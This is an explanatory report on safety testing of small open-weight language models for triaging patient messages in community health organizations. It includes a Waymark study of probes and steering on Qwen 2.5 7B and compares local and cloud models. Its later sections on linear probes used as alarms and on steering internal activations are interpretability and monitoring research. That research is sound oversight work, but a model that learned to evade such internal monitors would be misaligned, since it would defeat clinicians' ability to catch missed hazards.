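# Safety practice for small open-weight models in community health organizations

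## Small open-weight models and the organizations that use them

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Most people use one through a company's website or app, and the model runs on that company's computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds) under a licence that lets others download and run them. Some open-weight models can run on one graphics card or a good laptop. Here, "small" means up to about 10 billion parameters, though usage varies. *PSEBench* (2026), a test of how well models sort reports of patient-safety incidents, lists as small both a 24-billion-parameter model and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, which is not open-weight.

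Community health organizations are clinics, nonprofits and care-management groups that serve mainly low-income patients, often outside hospitals. Some now run, adapt or test small open-weight models. Their budgets and staffing determine much of what they can do to keep the models safe.

### The organizations and their staff

In the United States, the largest network of this kind is the federally funded health centers, primary care clinics that treat people regardless of their ability to pay. KFF's *Community Health Center Patients, Financing, and Services* (2026) counts 1,356 of them, with 32.7 million patients in 2025. Two thirds of the patients had incomes at or below the poverty level, about half had Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and 27% were best served in a language other than English. The centers employed nearly 321,000 full-time-equivalent workers, including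 clinicians, dentists, counselors and support staff.

The centers have little money to spare and few technical staff. Their combined net margin in 2025 was 1.1% of $55.4 billion in revenue, after a loss the year before. That is about $450,000 for an average center, and seven in ten centers are small, with 25,000 patients or fewer. The median center had 2.08 full-time IT workers in 2023, according to *Health Information Technology and Data Needs Assessment* (Hurlbert and Flowers, 2025), a report for the National Association of Community Health Centers (NACHC).

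Care-management groups look for patients with complex needs and coordinate their care by phone, message or home visit. Waymark Care, which works with Medicaid patients, sends out teams of community health workers, pharmacists, therapists and care coordinators. Community health workers are trained members of the community they serve, usually without a clinical licence. *UnitedHealthcare Health Teams With Community Health Workers*, from Trust for America's Health, describes how these workers at one large Medicaid insurer teach patients when to use an emergency department and sometimes go with them to the doctor.

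How insurers pay for this work affects the incentive to automate it. Joo, Morenz and colleagues (2025), in *Care management services at safety-net clinics in the United States*, explain that Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for older people, pays for each service after it is provided, while Medicaid plans in some states pay a fixed sum per member per month. Under a fixed sum, every extra phone call costs the group money without adding revenue. This gives the group a reason to use a tool that handles routine messages, but also to cut back on the staff who check it.

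The third type is the nonprofit that answers patients' messages. Jacaranda Health, for example, runs a message service in Kenya where pregnant women and new mothers send questions, and a human team handles the ones that need a person. Similar groups work in Nigeria and India.

### What a model might do for them

A model can sort incoming messages by urgency, summarize notes before a visit, draft a reply or suggest a next step. In Hurlbert and Flowers' survey, 73% of health centers saw a major opportunity in automated documentation, 54% in responding to patient messages and 49% in recommending treatments.

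At Recovery Consultants of Atlanta, where a clinician may see as many as 40 patients in a day at a homeless shelter, one provider uses a tool that turns recorded conversations into clinical notes. The provider still has to cut unnecessary material from the notes, according to *An Atlanta recovery center is using AI to connect with vulnerable patients* (Kayser, 2026). *AI-Based Platform Supports Community Health Workers in Street Medicine Program* (Healthcare Innovation, 2026) describes a California street medicine program in which a tablet or laptop prompts community health workers with questions during the visit and completes a record for a physician to review. Both tools come from companies, and neither article names the underlying model.

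In both examples a clinician reads the output before anyone acts on it. Sorting messages is riskier. If a model puts an urgent message at the bottom of the queue, staff may not read it for hours, and they can't see from the screen that there was an error.

### Parameters, memory and fine-tuning

Whether an organization can run a model on its own machine depends first on memory. Each parameter takes up a certain number of bits, and eight bits make a byte. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each:

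8 billion × 16 bits = 128 billion bits = 16 billion bytes, or about 16 GB

Quantization means storing the same parameters at lower precision. At 4 bits each:

8 billion × 4 bits = 32 billion bits = 4 billion bytes, or about 4 GB

The 16-bit version needs a fairly expensive graphics card, while the 4-bit version fits on many laptops. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, needs about 1,340 GB at 16 bits and 335 GB at 4 bits, so open weights alone do not make a model practical for a clinic to run.

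Running a model takes somewhat more memory than its parameters alone. Quantized files also hold scaling factors, so a 4-bit model can take closer to 4.5 or 5 bits per parameter. The machine must also store intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text it is processing. For Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used model from Meta, those results take about 0.13 MB per token at 16 bits, so a patient history of 8,000 tokens adds about 1 GB for each request in progress.

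Quantization can change a model's answers. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software rounds each parameter to the nearest one available. An organization that reads a good test result for the 16-bit version and then installs the 4-bit version has not tested the model it will use with patients.

Fine-tuning trains a general base model further on examples from one field. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, for instance, is Llama 3.1 8B with additional training in medical reasoning. Fine-tuning takes more memory than running a model, though common shortcuts reduce the requirement by training only a small set of added parameters. It can also correct one fault while introducing another. *MedGuardBench* (2026) trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters as guardrails, which are separate checks that block, change or escalate another model's input or output. On data from real patients, the trained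 models could identify the relevant hazard but flagged too many cases. The untrained models scored better on the overall verdict but identified no hazards, so a clinic that looked only at the verdict score would have picked a guardrail that could not identify the danger.

### Counting errors in 100 messages

Suppose a service receives 100 messages, 10 of them urgent, and a model decides which to flag for a nurse. The numbers are invented.

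| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the message | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Model does not flag it | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of urgent cases that the system flags, which in this example is 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it leaves unflagged, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Escalation is the next step, when a flagged case goes to a human who can act on it. In this example, a nurse receives 17 messages, 9 of which are not urgent.

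The ratio of true to false alarms falls when emergencies are rarer. With the same sensitivity and specificity, and 10 urgent messages among 1,000, the nurse would receive 8 true alarms and 99 false ones. A large hospital may have a staffed call center to handle these alerts. A team of three is more likely to start skimming them, and would then miss more urgent messages than the sensitivity measured in testing suggests. The two urgent messages that the model missed are harder to find than the false alarms, because somebody has to read a sample of the messages it did not flag.

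### Why run a model locally

Local deployment means running the model on machines the organization controls instead of calling a supplier's cloud service. Open weights make this possible, but an organization can also run an open-weight model on a rented remote server.

Privacy is the most obvious reason to run a model locally, since messages about pregnancy, addiction or immigration worries need not leave the building. Of the health centers that Hurlbert and Flowers surveyed, 72% said that worry about sharing patient data, even just to evaluate a model, was a challenge. Cost is a less certain reason. A local model has no fee per message, but it needs hardware and someone to maintain it, and a cloud service may well be cheaper for a low volume of messages.

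Poor internet connections are a reason to run a model locally mainly for workers in the field, such as someone with a laptop in a village or a shelter. The reason is weak for a typical American clinic, since only 6% of the surveyed centers named their own site's broadband as a barrier to telehealth. Running the model locally doesn't help a patient who texts from home, because the patient needs a signal wherever the model runs.

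A cloud supplier can change or withdraw a model, so a test run in March may not describe the model in use in June. A downloaded model stays the same, so validation (testing a system beforehand on the task and patients it will be used for) remains useful for longer. Any faults in the model also remain until someone replaces it.

An organization that deploys a model locally takes on work that a supplier might otherwise share. It has to secure the machine, control who can read the logs, repeat the tests after any change to the model or its instructions, and keep the service running when the one person who understands it is on leave. It also has to monitor the model's output and effects after launch. Only 32% of health centers told Hurlbert and Flowers that they had sufficient resources to evaluate machine learning and predictive models, and 90% named a lack of capacity to manage AI tools as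 a challenge. Sharing the work might help, since 90% said they would be comfortable with NACHC as a partner in evaluating predictive models.

Buying from a vendor does not remove the problem, however. Two thirds of the centers complained that vendors do not give them the information they need to decide about these tools. A clinic can at least run any tests it likes on an open-weight model, if it has the staff.

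### How common local use is

Nobody appears to have counted how many community health organizations use small open-weight models. The best survey of health centers is Hurlbert and Flowers', from the summer of 2024, in which 19% of 310 centers used generative AI and another 33% planned to within a year. The question gave note-taking tools and patient-facing chatbots as examples. The survey did not cover whether the models were open-weight or where they ran. The response rate was 23%, and the centers that answered reported a median of four people supporting health IT, about twice the national median for IT staff. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but better-equipped centers were probably more likely to reply.

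Official statistics will not fill the gap soon. Health centers must file an annual form with HRSA, the federal agency that funds them. *Proposed Uniform Data System Changes for Calendar Year 2026* (HRSA, 2025), a draft of that form, includes a question about which vendor supplies the center's record system but none about AI.

Wider surveys show that AI use is growing but provide little information about small open-weight models in community health organizations. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts Census Bureau data showing that the share of health and social care businesses using AI rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026, though the wording of the question changed during that period. HealthExec's *Large language models, other GenAI options stimulating tech purchasing in healthcare* reported on a 2024 industry survey in which 24% of respondents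 used open-source models and 21% used small open-source ones. However, that survey covered the health industry at large and is now two years old.

In the documented cases, health centers buy AI that comes with, or plugs into, the record system they already have. CHCANYS, New York's association of health centers, advises members to put "vendor-integrated solutions" first because they lower implementation costs and simplify contracts. OCHIN (2026), a nonprofit that supports record systems for such clinics, describes how Signature Health, a community provider, began a pilot of the note-taking product DAX Copilot in 2023 and added a second, Abridge, in July 2025. NACHC has a partnership with the record vendor eClinicalWorks, which will offer bundled AI products through a NACHC program, according to Healthcare Innovation's *NACHC, eClinicalWorks Partner to Advance AI at Community Health Centers*.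 In *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*, Zionts and Tahir (2026) expect the federal $50 billion Rural Health Transformation Program to bring many new AI tools to rural areas, despite little evidence that they improve access or health there.

The claim that community health organizations increasingly run their own small models rests on a few documented cases. Many of these fit the claim only partly, because the model is small and open-weight but runs on rented machines, or it runs locally but only in a test.

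### Alignment risk

Alignment risk is the risk that a model's behaviour departs from what its operator and patients intend, even when it has the relevant knowledge. Suppose a woman late in pregnancy writes that she has a bad headache and sees spots, possible signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. A model with no information about pre-eclampsia will miss the danger, and better medical training data might fix that. Another model might answer an exam question on pre-eclampsia correctly and still advise her to rest and drink water. More medical text may do little for this second model, which needs different instructions, training on how to act, a guardrail or a human reader.

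In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) instructed 13 models to decline medical questions when unsure and scored how often they did so in 15 languages. Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, scored about 91% in a middle group of languages (Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali) but 24.5% in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. Testing it only in Bengali would not have shown an operator how it behaves in Swahili. Medical fine-tuning did not ensure caution either. In the middle group, the three medical models scored between 40% and 42%, while the three small general models scored between 71% and 91%.

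Scores like these don't show why a model fails. Phi-4-mini may understand the instruction in Swahili but fail to follow it, or it may barely understand Swahili. To distinguish the two, researchers have to compare a model's internal representations with its output. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a Waymark study, makes that comparison for one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, using Medicaid messages and physician-written cases.

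## Waymark's test of two small models on Medicaid messages

Basu and colleagues gave two small models 400 cases and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard. A physician wrote 200 of the cases as short vignettes. The other 200 were real messages from Medicaid encounters, with identifying details removed. Three physicians labelled every case and settled disagreements by consensus. They found 132 hazards among the vignettes and 12 among the real messages. The hazards included anaphylaxis, suicide risk, drug interactions, prescription problems and privacy concerns.

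Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is a general-purpose model from Alibaba that anyone can download. Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, also runs on a user's own machine. It routes its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts, which a user can inspect and turn up or down. The researchers ran Steerling on an Apple computer and did most of the Qwen work on rented cloud graphics cards. Neither model was in live use.

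Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45%. Steerling detected 51, or 35%.

### Twelve hazards in 200 messages

Those overall figures come mostly from the written vignettes. A care-management group would want Qwen's results on the real messages, which were as follows.

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen flags the message | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| Qwen clears the message | 9 | 170 | 179 |
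| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

Sensitivity falls to 25% (3 of 12), while specificity is 90% (170 of 188). Staff never see those two numbers, though. They see a flag or a clearance, and need to know how far to trust it:

Flags that are right: 3 ÷ 21 = 14%

Cleared messages that are hazards: 9 ÷ 179 = 5%

All messages that are hazards: 12 ÷ 200 = 6%

A clearance from Qwen therefore lowers the chance of a hazard only from 6% to 5%, so a team that stopped reading cleared messages would take nearly the same risk per message as a team that skipped messages at random. Qwen's flags are somewhat more useful. A nurse who read the 21 flagged messages would find three hazards, while 21 messages picked at random would contain about one. Steerling's flags did not help, since 4 of the 66 messages it flagged were hazards, the same 6% as in the whole set.

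Accuracy alone would not show these results. Qwen classified 173 of the 200 real messages correctly (86.5%), but a program that cleared every message would have scored 94%.

With only twelve hazards, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen's sensitivity on real messages is wide, from 7% to 59%. Even at 59%, Qwen would miss about four hazards in ten. Steerling caught just one more real hazard than Qwen, so the test can't rank the two models.

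Performance also varied by type of hazard and, perhaps, by the patient's race or ethnicity. On the written vignettes, Steerling caught 8 of 13 obstetric emergencies but none of the 10 cases about reconciling a patient's medications. When the researchers varied the patients' race or ethnicity in the same vignettes, it caught 64 of the 132 hazards for Black patients, 59 for white patients and 49 for Hispanic patients. The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant, but the researchers used a test that compares separate groups. Comparing each vignette with its own variants would have been more likely to detect a real difference.

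### How an answer became a miss

Both models answered in free text. A program then searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911", "urgent care" or "call your doctor", and counted the answer as a detection if it found one. Otherwise it counted the answer as a clearance.

The phrase list was too narrow. It didn't include wording such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", although it was natural for the model to refer to the patient in the third person because the prompt said a care coordinator was sharing the message. When Basu and colleagues applied a looser list, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%, or 105 of 144 hazards. About half of the original 79 misses were therefore answers that recommended action in words the first program didn't recognize.

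Some of the remaining 39 may have a similar cause. Twenty-one of the written hazards concerned privacy. When a relative asks for a patient's records, a good answer is to check for permission, which need not involve a doctor or an ambulance. The list could also produce the opposite error, because an answer saying the emergency room is unnecessary still contains "emergency room".

A clinic would face the same problem. Its message-sorting software has to turn the model's text into a place in a queue, and a poor phrase list can put an urgent message at the bottom even when the model's advice was right. The clinic would need to test this conversion along with the model.

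### The dispute over answer formats

Basu and colleagues used free text because of an argument over a different triage test. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 vignettes and ran each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The tool could not ask questions and had to pick one of four letters. A meant that the patient could stay home and watch the symptoms, B that an appointment in the next few weeks was soon enough, C that the patient needed a doctor in the next day or two, and D that the patient should go straight to an emergency department.

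The tool chose C when the right answer was D in 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%). In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a patient-safety physician at the University of California, San Francisco, called this a clear risk to patients. But the 64 responses came from only four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the tool made no such error in 128 responses. The error rate across all six conditions was 17%.

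In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the 52% came from requiring models to answer with a letter. Their first experiment used an asthma case of their own. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency letter in none of 25 runs but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 4 correct runs with letters to 25 in its own words. Two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats. An early version of the paper, the one Basu and colleagues cite, concluded that the format and not the model's capability caused the failures.

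The group then ran the original 60 vignettes on six large models, and the effect changed direction. On the four emergency vignettes, the models' answers fell short of D in 17% of cases with the original prompt, 50% when the vignettes were rewritten as patient messages and answered in free text, and 21% when the rewritten messages also asked for a single letter. All the free-text "misses" were scored C, and they typically advised the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The two language models that scored the answers had to reduce that plan to one letter. The group withdrew the stronger claim and changed the title to "not only model capability".

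Small models also differ in whether they do better answering with letters or in free text. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models on the 60 vignettes. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 55% with letters and 72% in free text, while the larger Gemma 3 12B scored 82% with letters and 72% in free text. Qwen3-8B also scored slightly lower in free text, but the difference could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B's low score with letters was largely due to how the letters were assigned, since its accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which advice.

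The answer format can therefore create apparent failures or hide real ones, but it does not explain every failure. *Sense and Sensitivity*, a physician-graded benchmark from September 2026, still found that strong models missed needed care and changed their recommendations when irrelevant wording changed. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. A community organization should test a model with the prompt, answer format and scoring it will use in service, because a published score from another format could be 10 or 15 points off in either direction.

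### What a linear probe measures

Even with the looser phrase list, Qwen missed 27% of hazards. Basu and colleagues looked at its internal activity to find out whether the model had the relevant information in those cases.

As Qwen processes a message, each of its 28 layers turns every token into a list of 3,584 numbers. The researchers averaged the lists across the message, giving one list per layer, and trained a linear probe on it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

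P(hazard) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers, w the weights, b a constant and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b but not the language model. The researchers trained each probe on four fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest, rotating the held-out fifth until they had tested every case.

Basu and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hazard gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The best probe, at layer 23, reached 0.982. They treat this as 98.2%, subtract Qwen's sensitivity of 45.1%, and report the difference of 53 percentage points as a gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

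That subtraction mixes two different measures. AUROC describes how well a classifier ranks cases, regardless of any cut-off, whereas sensitivity depends on the cut-off chosen. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.982 could have a sensitivity of 20% if its operator set the cut-off high enough.

The published accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The layer-23 probe classified 96.25% of the 400 cases correctly, with 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, its sensitivity would be about 90%, well above Qwen's 45% or 73%. The probe therefore outperformed the model's answers on this set of cases, but it is harder to say whether it did so by detecting danger.

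### Did the probe learn danger or writing style?

Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from the written vignettes. Of the 256 harmless cases, 188 were real messages. A physician's vignette probably reads quite differently from a real encounter message, so a classifier could do well just by telling the two kinds of text apart. Suppose it labelled every vignette a hazard and every real message harmless:

Hazards labelled correctly: 132 ÷ 144 = 0.917

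Harmless cases labelled correctly: 188 ÷ 256 = 0.734

For a classifier with only two possible scores, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or about 0.83 here. A classifier using only the text's source would therefore achieve about two thirds of the probe's improvement over guessing (from 0.5 to 0.982), without any medical information.

The probe must have picked up more than the source of each text, because a classifier using only the source would make 80 errors and the probe made 15. But those 15 could include all 12 hazards in real messages. The AUROC doesn't show whether the probe detected them either. If the probe ranked every hazard in the written vignettes perfectly, the 12 real ones need only have outranked about 78% of the harmless cases on average to produce the published figure. Basu and colleagues break the results down by layer in their appendix but not by text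 source, so the probe's performance on real messages alone is unknown. They have published the vignettes and the code, so an outside group could at least repeat the analysis on the written half.

The results by layer give another reason for doubt. The probe already reached 0.964 at layer 0, where a model has processed little or nothing about how words relate to each other, so an average taken there mostly reflects which words the message contains. Later layers added less than 0.02. A LessWrong post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, describes a similar pattern in probes for harmful requests. Those probes scored about 0.9 or higher even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing, probably because a few telltale words separated the two classes, according to the post.

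All 60 vignettes in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study of small models came from one set, which avoids the problem of mixed sources. Their probes identified cases that might need emergency care with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. However, the vignettes come in pairs that describe the same patient with and without test results. The researchers held out one vignette at a time, which would normally leave the other one from the pair in the training set with the same label, so a probe could score well by matching details of the patient.

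They also placed probes at the last token before the answer, where the model selects its reply. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC there fell to about 0.5, no better than chance, while Gemma 4B kept most of the signal, with an AUROC of 0.87. If that result holds up, some small models process the signs of urgency in a message and then largely lose them before answering. The first version of the paper, titled *Internal Representation, Not Clinical Knowledge*, attributed the failure to the output format, but the revised version leaves the cause open.

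The probe was trained on about 320 labelled cases that showed where three physicians draw the line between a hazard and a routine problem, while Qwen had only a short prompt. Part of the 53-point gap may arise because the prompt didn't specify where that line was, and better instructions or a few examples might fix that. The evidence that Qwen contains the relevant knowledge and doesn't use it is suggestive, but much weaker than the size of the gap implies.

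### Four attempts to correct the answers from inside

If the information is present, it might be possible to steer the model, which means changing its internal activity while it writes. Basu and colleagues tried four steering methods and, for each, counted the hazards that the model newly caught and those it newly missed.

| Method | Model | Misses corrected | Detections broken |
|---|---|---|---|
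| Switch off hazard concepts | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switch off random concepts (control) | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Fix 20 autoencoder features | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector, strength 10 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The first method used Steerling's built-in concepts. For each written vignette, the researchers chose the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard and set them to fixed levels. Even at the best setting, zero, which switched the concepts off, the model lost more correct detections than it gained. Switching off random concepts had much the same effect, so the changes seem to come from disturbing the model in general. The concepts were barely active to begin with, and 99.92% of their values were below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

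Guide Labs, which makes Steerling, is more optimistic. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes suppressing concepts to stop the model from producing harmful text such as instructions for explosives. Both results could be right, since removing a topic from an answer may be easier than getting a model to add a missing warning.

For the second method, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a layer's activity into thousands of features, ideally each with a recognizable meaning. They found 3,695 features that differed between hazards and harmless cases and held the top 20 at levels typical of detected hazards. No outcome changed, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues think that later layers compensated for the edit. That is plausible, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed at most 2 of 60 answers by editing Gemma 4B. But editing random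 features also changed nothing, and a software fault that kept the edits from reaching the model would have produced the same result.

The third method began with the logit lens, which converts a layer's activity into a ranking of possible next words. Words such as "911" and "ambulance" ranked around 13,000th on average at the final layer, even for hazards that Qwen caught. The low ranking is not very surprising, because an answer seldom opens with "911". The researchers then subtracted the average layer 22 activity for missed hazards from the average for caught ones, and added the difference to the model's activity as it wrote, which they call activation patching. At strength 1, the model caught six hazards it had originally missed but missed six it had originally caught. At strength 5, those numbers were 16 and five.

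The fourth method, the truthfulness separator vector, is nearly the same calculation one layer later. It gave the best result in the study, with 19 corrections and four broken detections at strength 10. A push in a random direction at strength 5 corrected three and broke nine, so the direction seems to matter. However, the researchers ran out of computing time before they could run that control at strength 10.

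Even this result is probably too favourable, because the researchers tested the vector on the same hazards they used to build it. They also give no false-alarm counts for the steered runs. Steering that makes Qwen say "call your doctor" more often would correct misses but also send more harmless messages to a nurse. In about half of the "missed" hazards used to build the vector, Qwen had recommended action in words that weren't on the phrase list, so part of the vector's effect may be on Qwen's phrasing rather than its judgement.

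Steering could still work in other cases. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five steering methods on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and found that success depended on the combination of method, model and target behaviour, and that poor combinations had side effects on other behaviours. But steering is not a usable fix today for a clinic with two IT workers, because it takes specialist skill and the best version in Waymark's test left 60 of 79 misses in place.

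### Using a probe as an alarm

Basu and colleagues suggest a simpler use for the probe, which is to alert a human without changing the model's answer. In the simplest version, software would run the probe on every message and send a nurse any message that the probe flags but the model does not. This takes very little extra computation. The organization needs access to the model's internal activity, which open weights provide and cloud services usually don't.

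A Czech project, *CG-Probes* (Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how well this might work. The team built probes to grade the urgency of cancer patients' questions from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a text's meaning. To keep the probes from learning the topic instead of the urgency, the team paired most of the urgent questions with harmless ones on the same subject, and tested the probes on subjects that were not in the training set.

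On 90 real questions, the medical-urgency probe's agreement with oncologists was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two oncologists agreed with each other at 0.78. An open-weight guardrail model with 20 billion parameters scored 0.64 but handled about one thirtieth as many questions in the same time. Clinicians can choose the score at which the probe escalates a message, which lets them match the number of alarms to the staff on duty.

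The project had no matched pairs for its third scale, the sensitivity of the subject matter, so the probe for that scale mostly learned to separate clinical questions from administrative ones. Topic explained 81% of the variation in the probe's scores, compared with 12% for medical urgency. Waymark trained its probe on mixed sources without matching, so that probe could make the same kind of error.

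If a probe did work on Waymark's real messages, it could greatly improve on Qwen's own answers. Suppose it flagged 90% of hazards and cleared 95% of harmless messages. In 1,000 messages with 60 hazards, a nurse would receive 101 flags, 54 of them for real hazards. At the rates in the test, Qwen's own answers would produce 105 flags, 15 of them for real hazards.

Twelve real hazards are far too few to check those assumed rates. If a probe caught 11 of them, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 65% to 98%. With 100 hazards, a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of about six points either way, but at Waymark's hazard rate of 6%, clinicians would have to read and label nearly 1,700 messages to find that many.

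## Local models compared with cloud models on clinic work

The most direct evidence on what an organization gives up by running its own model comes from Mass General Brigham, a large hospital system in Boston. Researchers there gave six models 1,303 patient messages from an online portal, 134 of them urgent. *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages* (Bruce, 2026) reports that GPT-5, a cloud model from OpenAI, missed none of the urgent messages, and that one locally run model matched the cloud tools. With only 134 urgent messages in the test, GPT-5's true miss rate could still be nearly 3%.

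*Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, by Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues, gives results for each model on 503 messages from an epilepsy clinic. It is an earlier version of a study published in full in *npj Digital Medicine*. Three models ran in the cloud, and three open-weight models ran on the hospital's own machines. Each model received only the text of the message and had to return one urgency label and one topic label. Five neurologists also labelled the messages, and 60 messages got an urgent label from at least three of them. The counts below are calculated from the study's rates.

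| Model | Where it ran | Urgent messages missed (of 60) | False alarms (of 443) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Cloud | 1 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | Cloud | 7 | 59 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Local | 11 | 53 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Cloud | 13 | 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Local | 15 | 82 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Local | 26 | 23 |

Meta's Llama 4 Scout came closest to the cloud models. It missed four more urgent messages than GPT-4o and raised six fewer false alarms, differences that chance could easily explain. GPT-5 caught ten more urgent messages than Scout, partly by flagging more messages of every kind. It would have sent a nurse 154 messages, compared with 102 for Scout. A clinic with enough staff to read the 52 extra messages would probably accept the added work to catch ten more urgent ones.

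The other two local models did worse. Gemma 3 27B, from Google, missed more urgent messages and raised more false alarms than GPT-4o. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the highest accuracy of the six models (90%) but missed 26 of the 60 urgent messages.

Scout's clearances were informative, unlike Qwen's in Waymark's Medicaid test. Of the 401 messages Scout cleared, 11 (3%) were urgent, compared with 12% of all messages. The local models also did well at sorting messages by topic. Gemma 3 27B chose the right topic 86% of the time, and Scout and GPT-4o each did 85% of the time.

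### What the neurologists called urgent

Moura Junior and colleagues conclude that such models can safely rule out urgent messages. They base this on the 13 messages that all five neurologists called urgent. Five of the six models caught all 13, but with so few messages, a model with a perfect score could still have a true sensitivity of only 75%. The neurologists disagreed about another 119 messages, even though they had practised together on 50 others.

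The definition of urgency also suits an epilepsy clinic better than most other services. The rating guide in the study's supplement lists "I'm out of medication" as urgent, which makes sense when a missed dose can cause a seizure. Prescription questions made up 19 of the 60 urgent messages. Under the guide, a patient who suspects high blood pressure and asks what to do can wait until the next business day. A maternal health service could not use that rule, because high blood pressure in pregnancy may mean pre-eclampsia.

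### The machine behind the matching model

None of the three local models is small. Scout has 109 billion parameters. It uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token, which makes it fast, but the machine has to hold all of them in memory:

109 billion × 4 bits = 436 billion bits, or about 55 GB

The model takes up 218 GB at 16 bits, and even the 4-bit version needs a data-center graphics card or several ordinary ones. Gemma 3 27B would fit on one good consumer card at 4 bits, but it missed a quarter of the urgent messages. Moura Junior and colleagues ran the models with Ollama and vLLM but don't name the hardware they used.

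The study therefore shows that a hospital can keep its messages on site without losing much accuracy, provided it can run a large model. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that already does this in daily work, running a model with 235 billion parameters on its own machines. Over five months, 1,028 staff held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information and draft documents. The Mass General Brigham models, by contrast, were not in live use, and the epilepsy messages dated from 2016 to 2020.

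### Four small models on 78 vignettes

Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison between models that fit on a laptop and a cloud service, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They ran four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters locally on 78 vignettes and compared the results with ChatGPT Health's answers from the earlier test by Ramaswamy and colleagues. The vignettes covered 39 cases, each written once with symptoms alone and once with examination findings and test results. The models chose from the same four levels of urgency, A to D.

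| | Right level | Too little urgency | Too much urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 66 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57 | 9 | 12 |
| Answering C every time | 48 | 12 | 18 |
| Mistral 7B | 46 | 26 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 39 | 34 | 5 |

The score in the row for answering C every time was calculated without running a model. When physicians had split between two neighbouring levels, the researchers accepted either one. They accepted both C (a doctor's visit within two days) and D (the emergency department) for 28 of the vignettes. Always answering C would have beaten two of the four small models.

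Gemma 2 9B scored within four vignettes of ChatGPT Health, a difference too small to show which is better on a test of this size. Gemma's errors were more often towards too little urgency, while ChatGPT Health's were more often towards too much. On the 12 vignettes where D was the only correct answer, DeepSeek-R1 7B recommended something less urgent in eight and Mistral 7B did so in seven, so neither is fit to sort messages from patients.

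A small change to the prompt moved some scores by more than the gap between Gemma and ChatGPT Health. When the researchers limited the explanation to two or three sentences, Mistral's accuracy rose from 59% to 74% and DeepSeek's fell from 50% to 30%. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the limit probably cut that reasoning short. Gemma and Qwen each lost less than four points.

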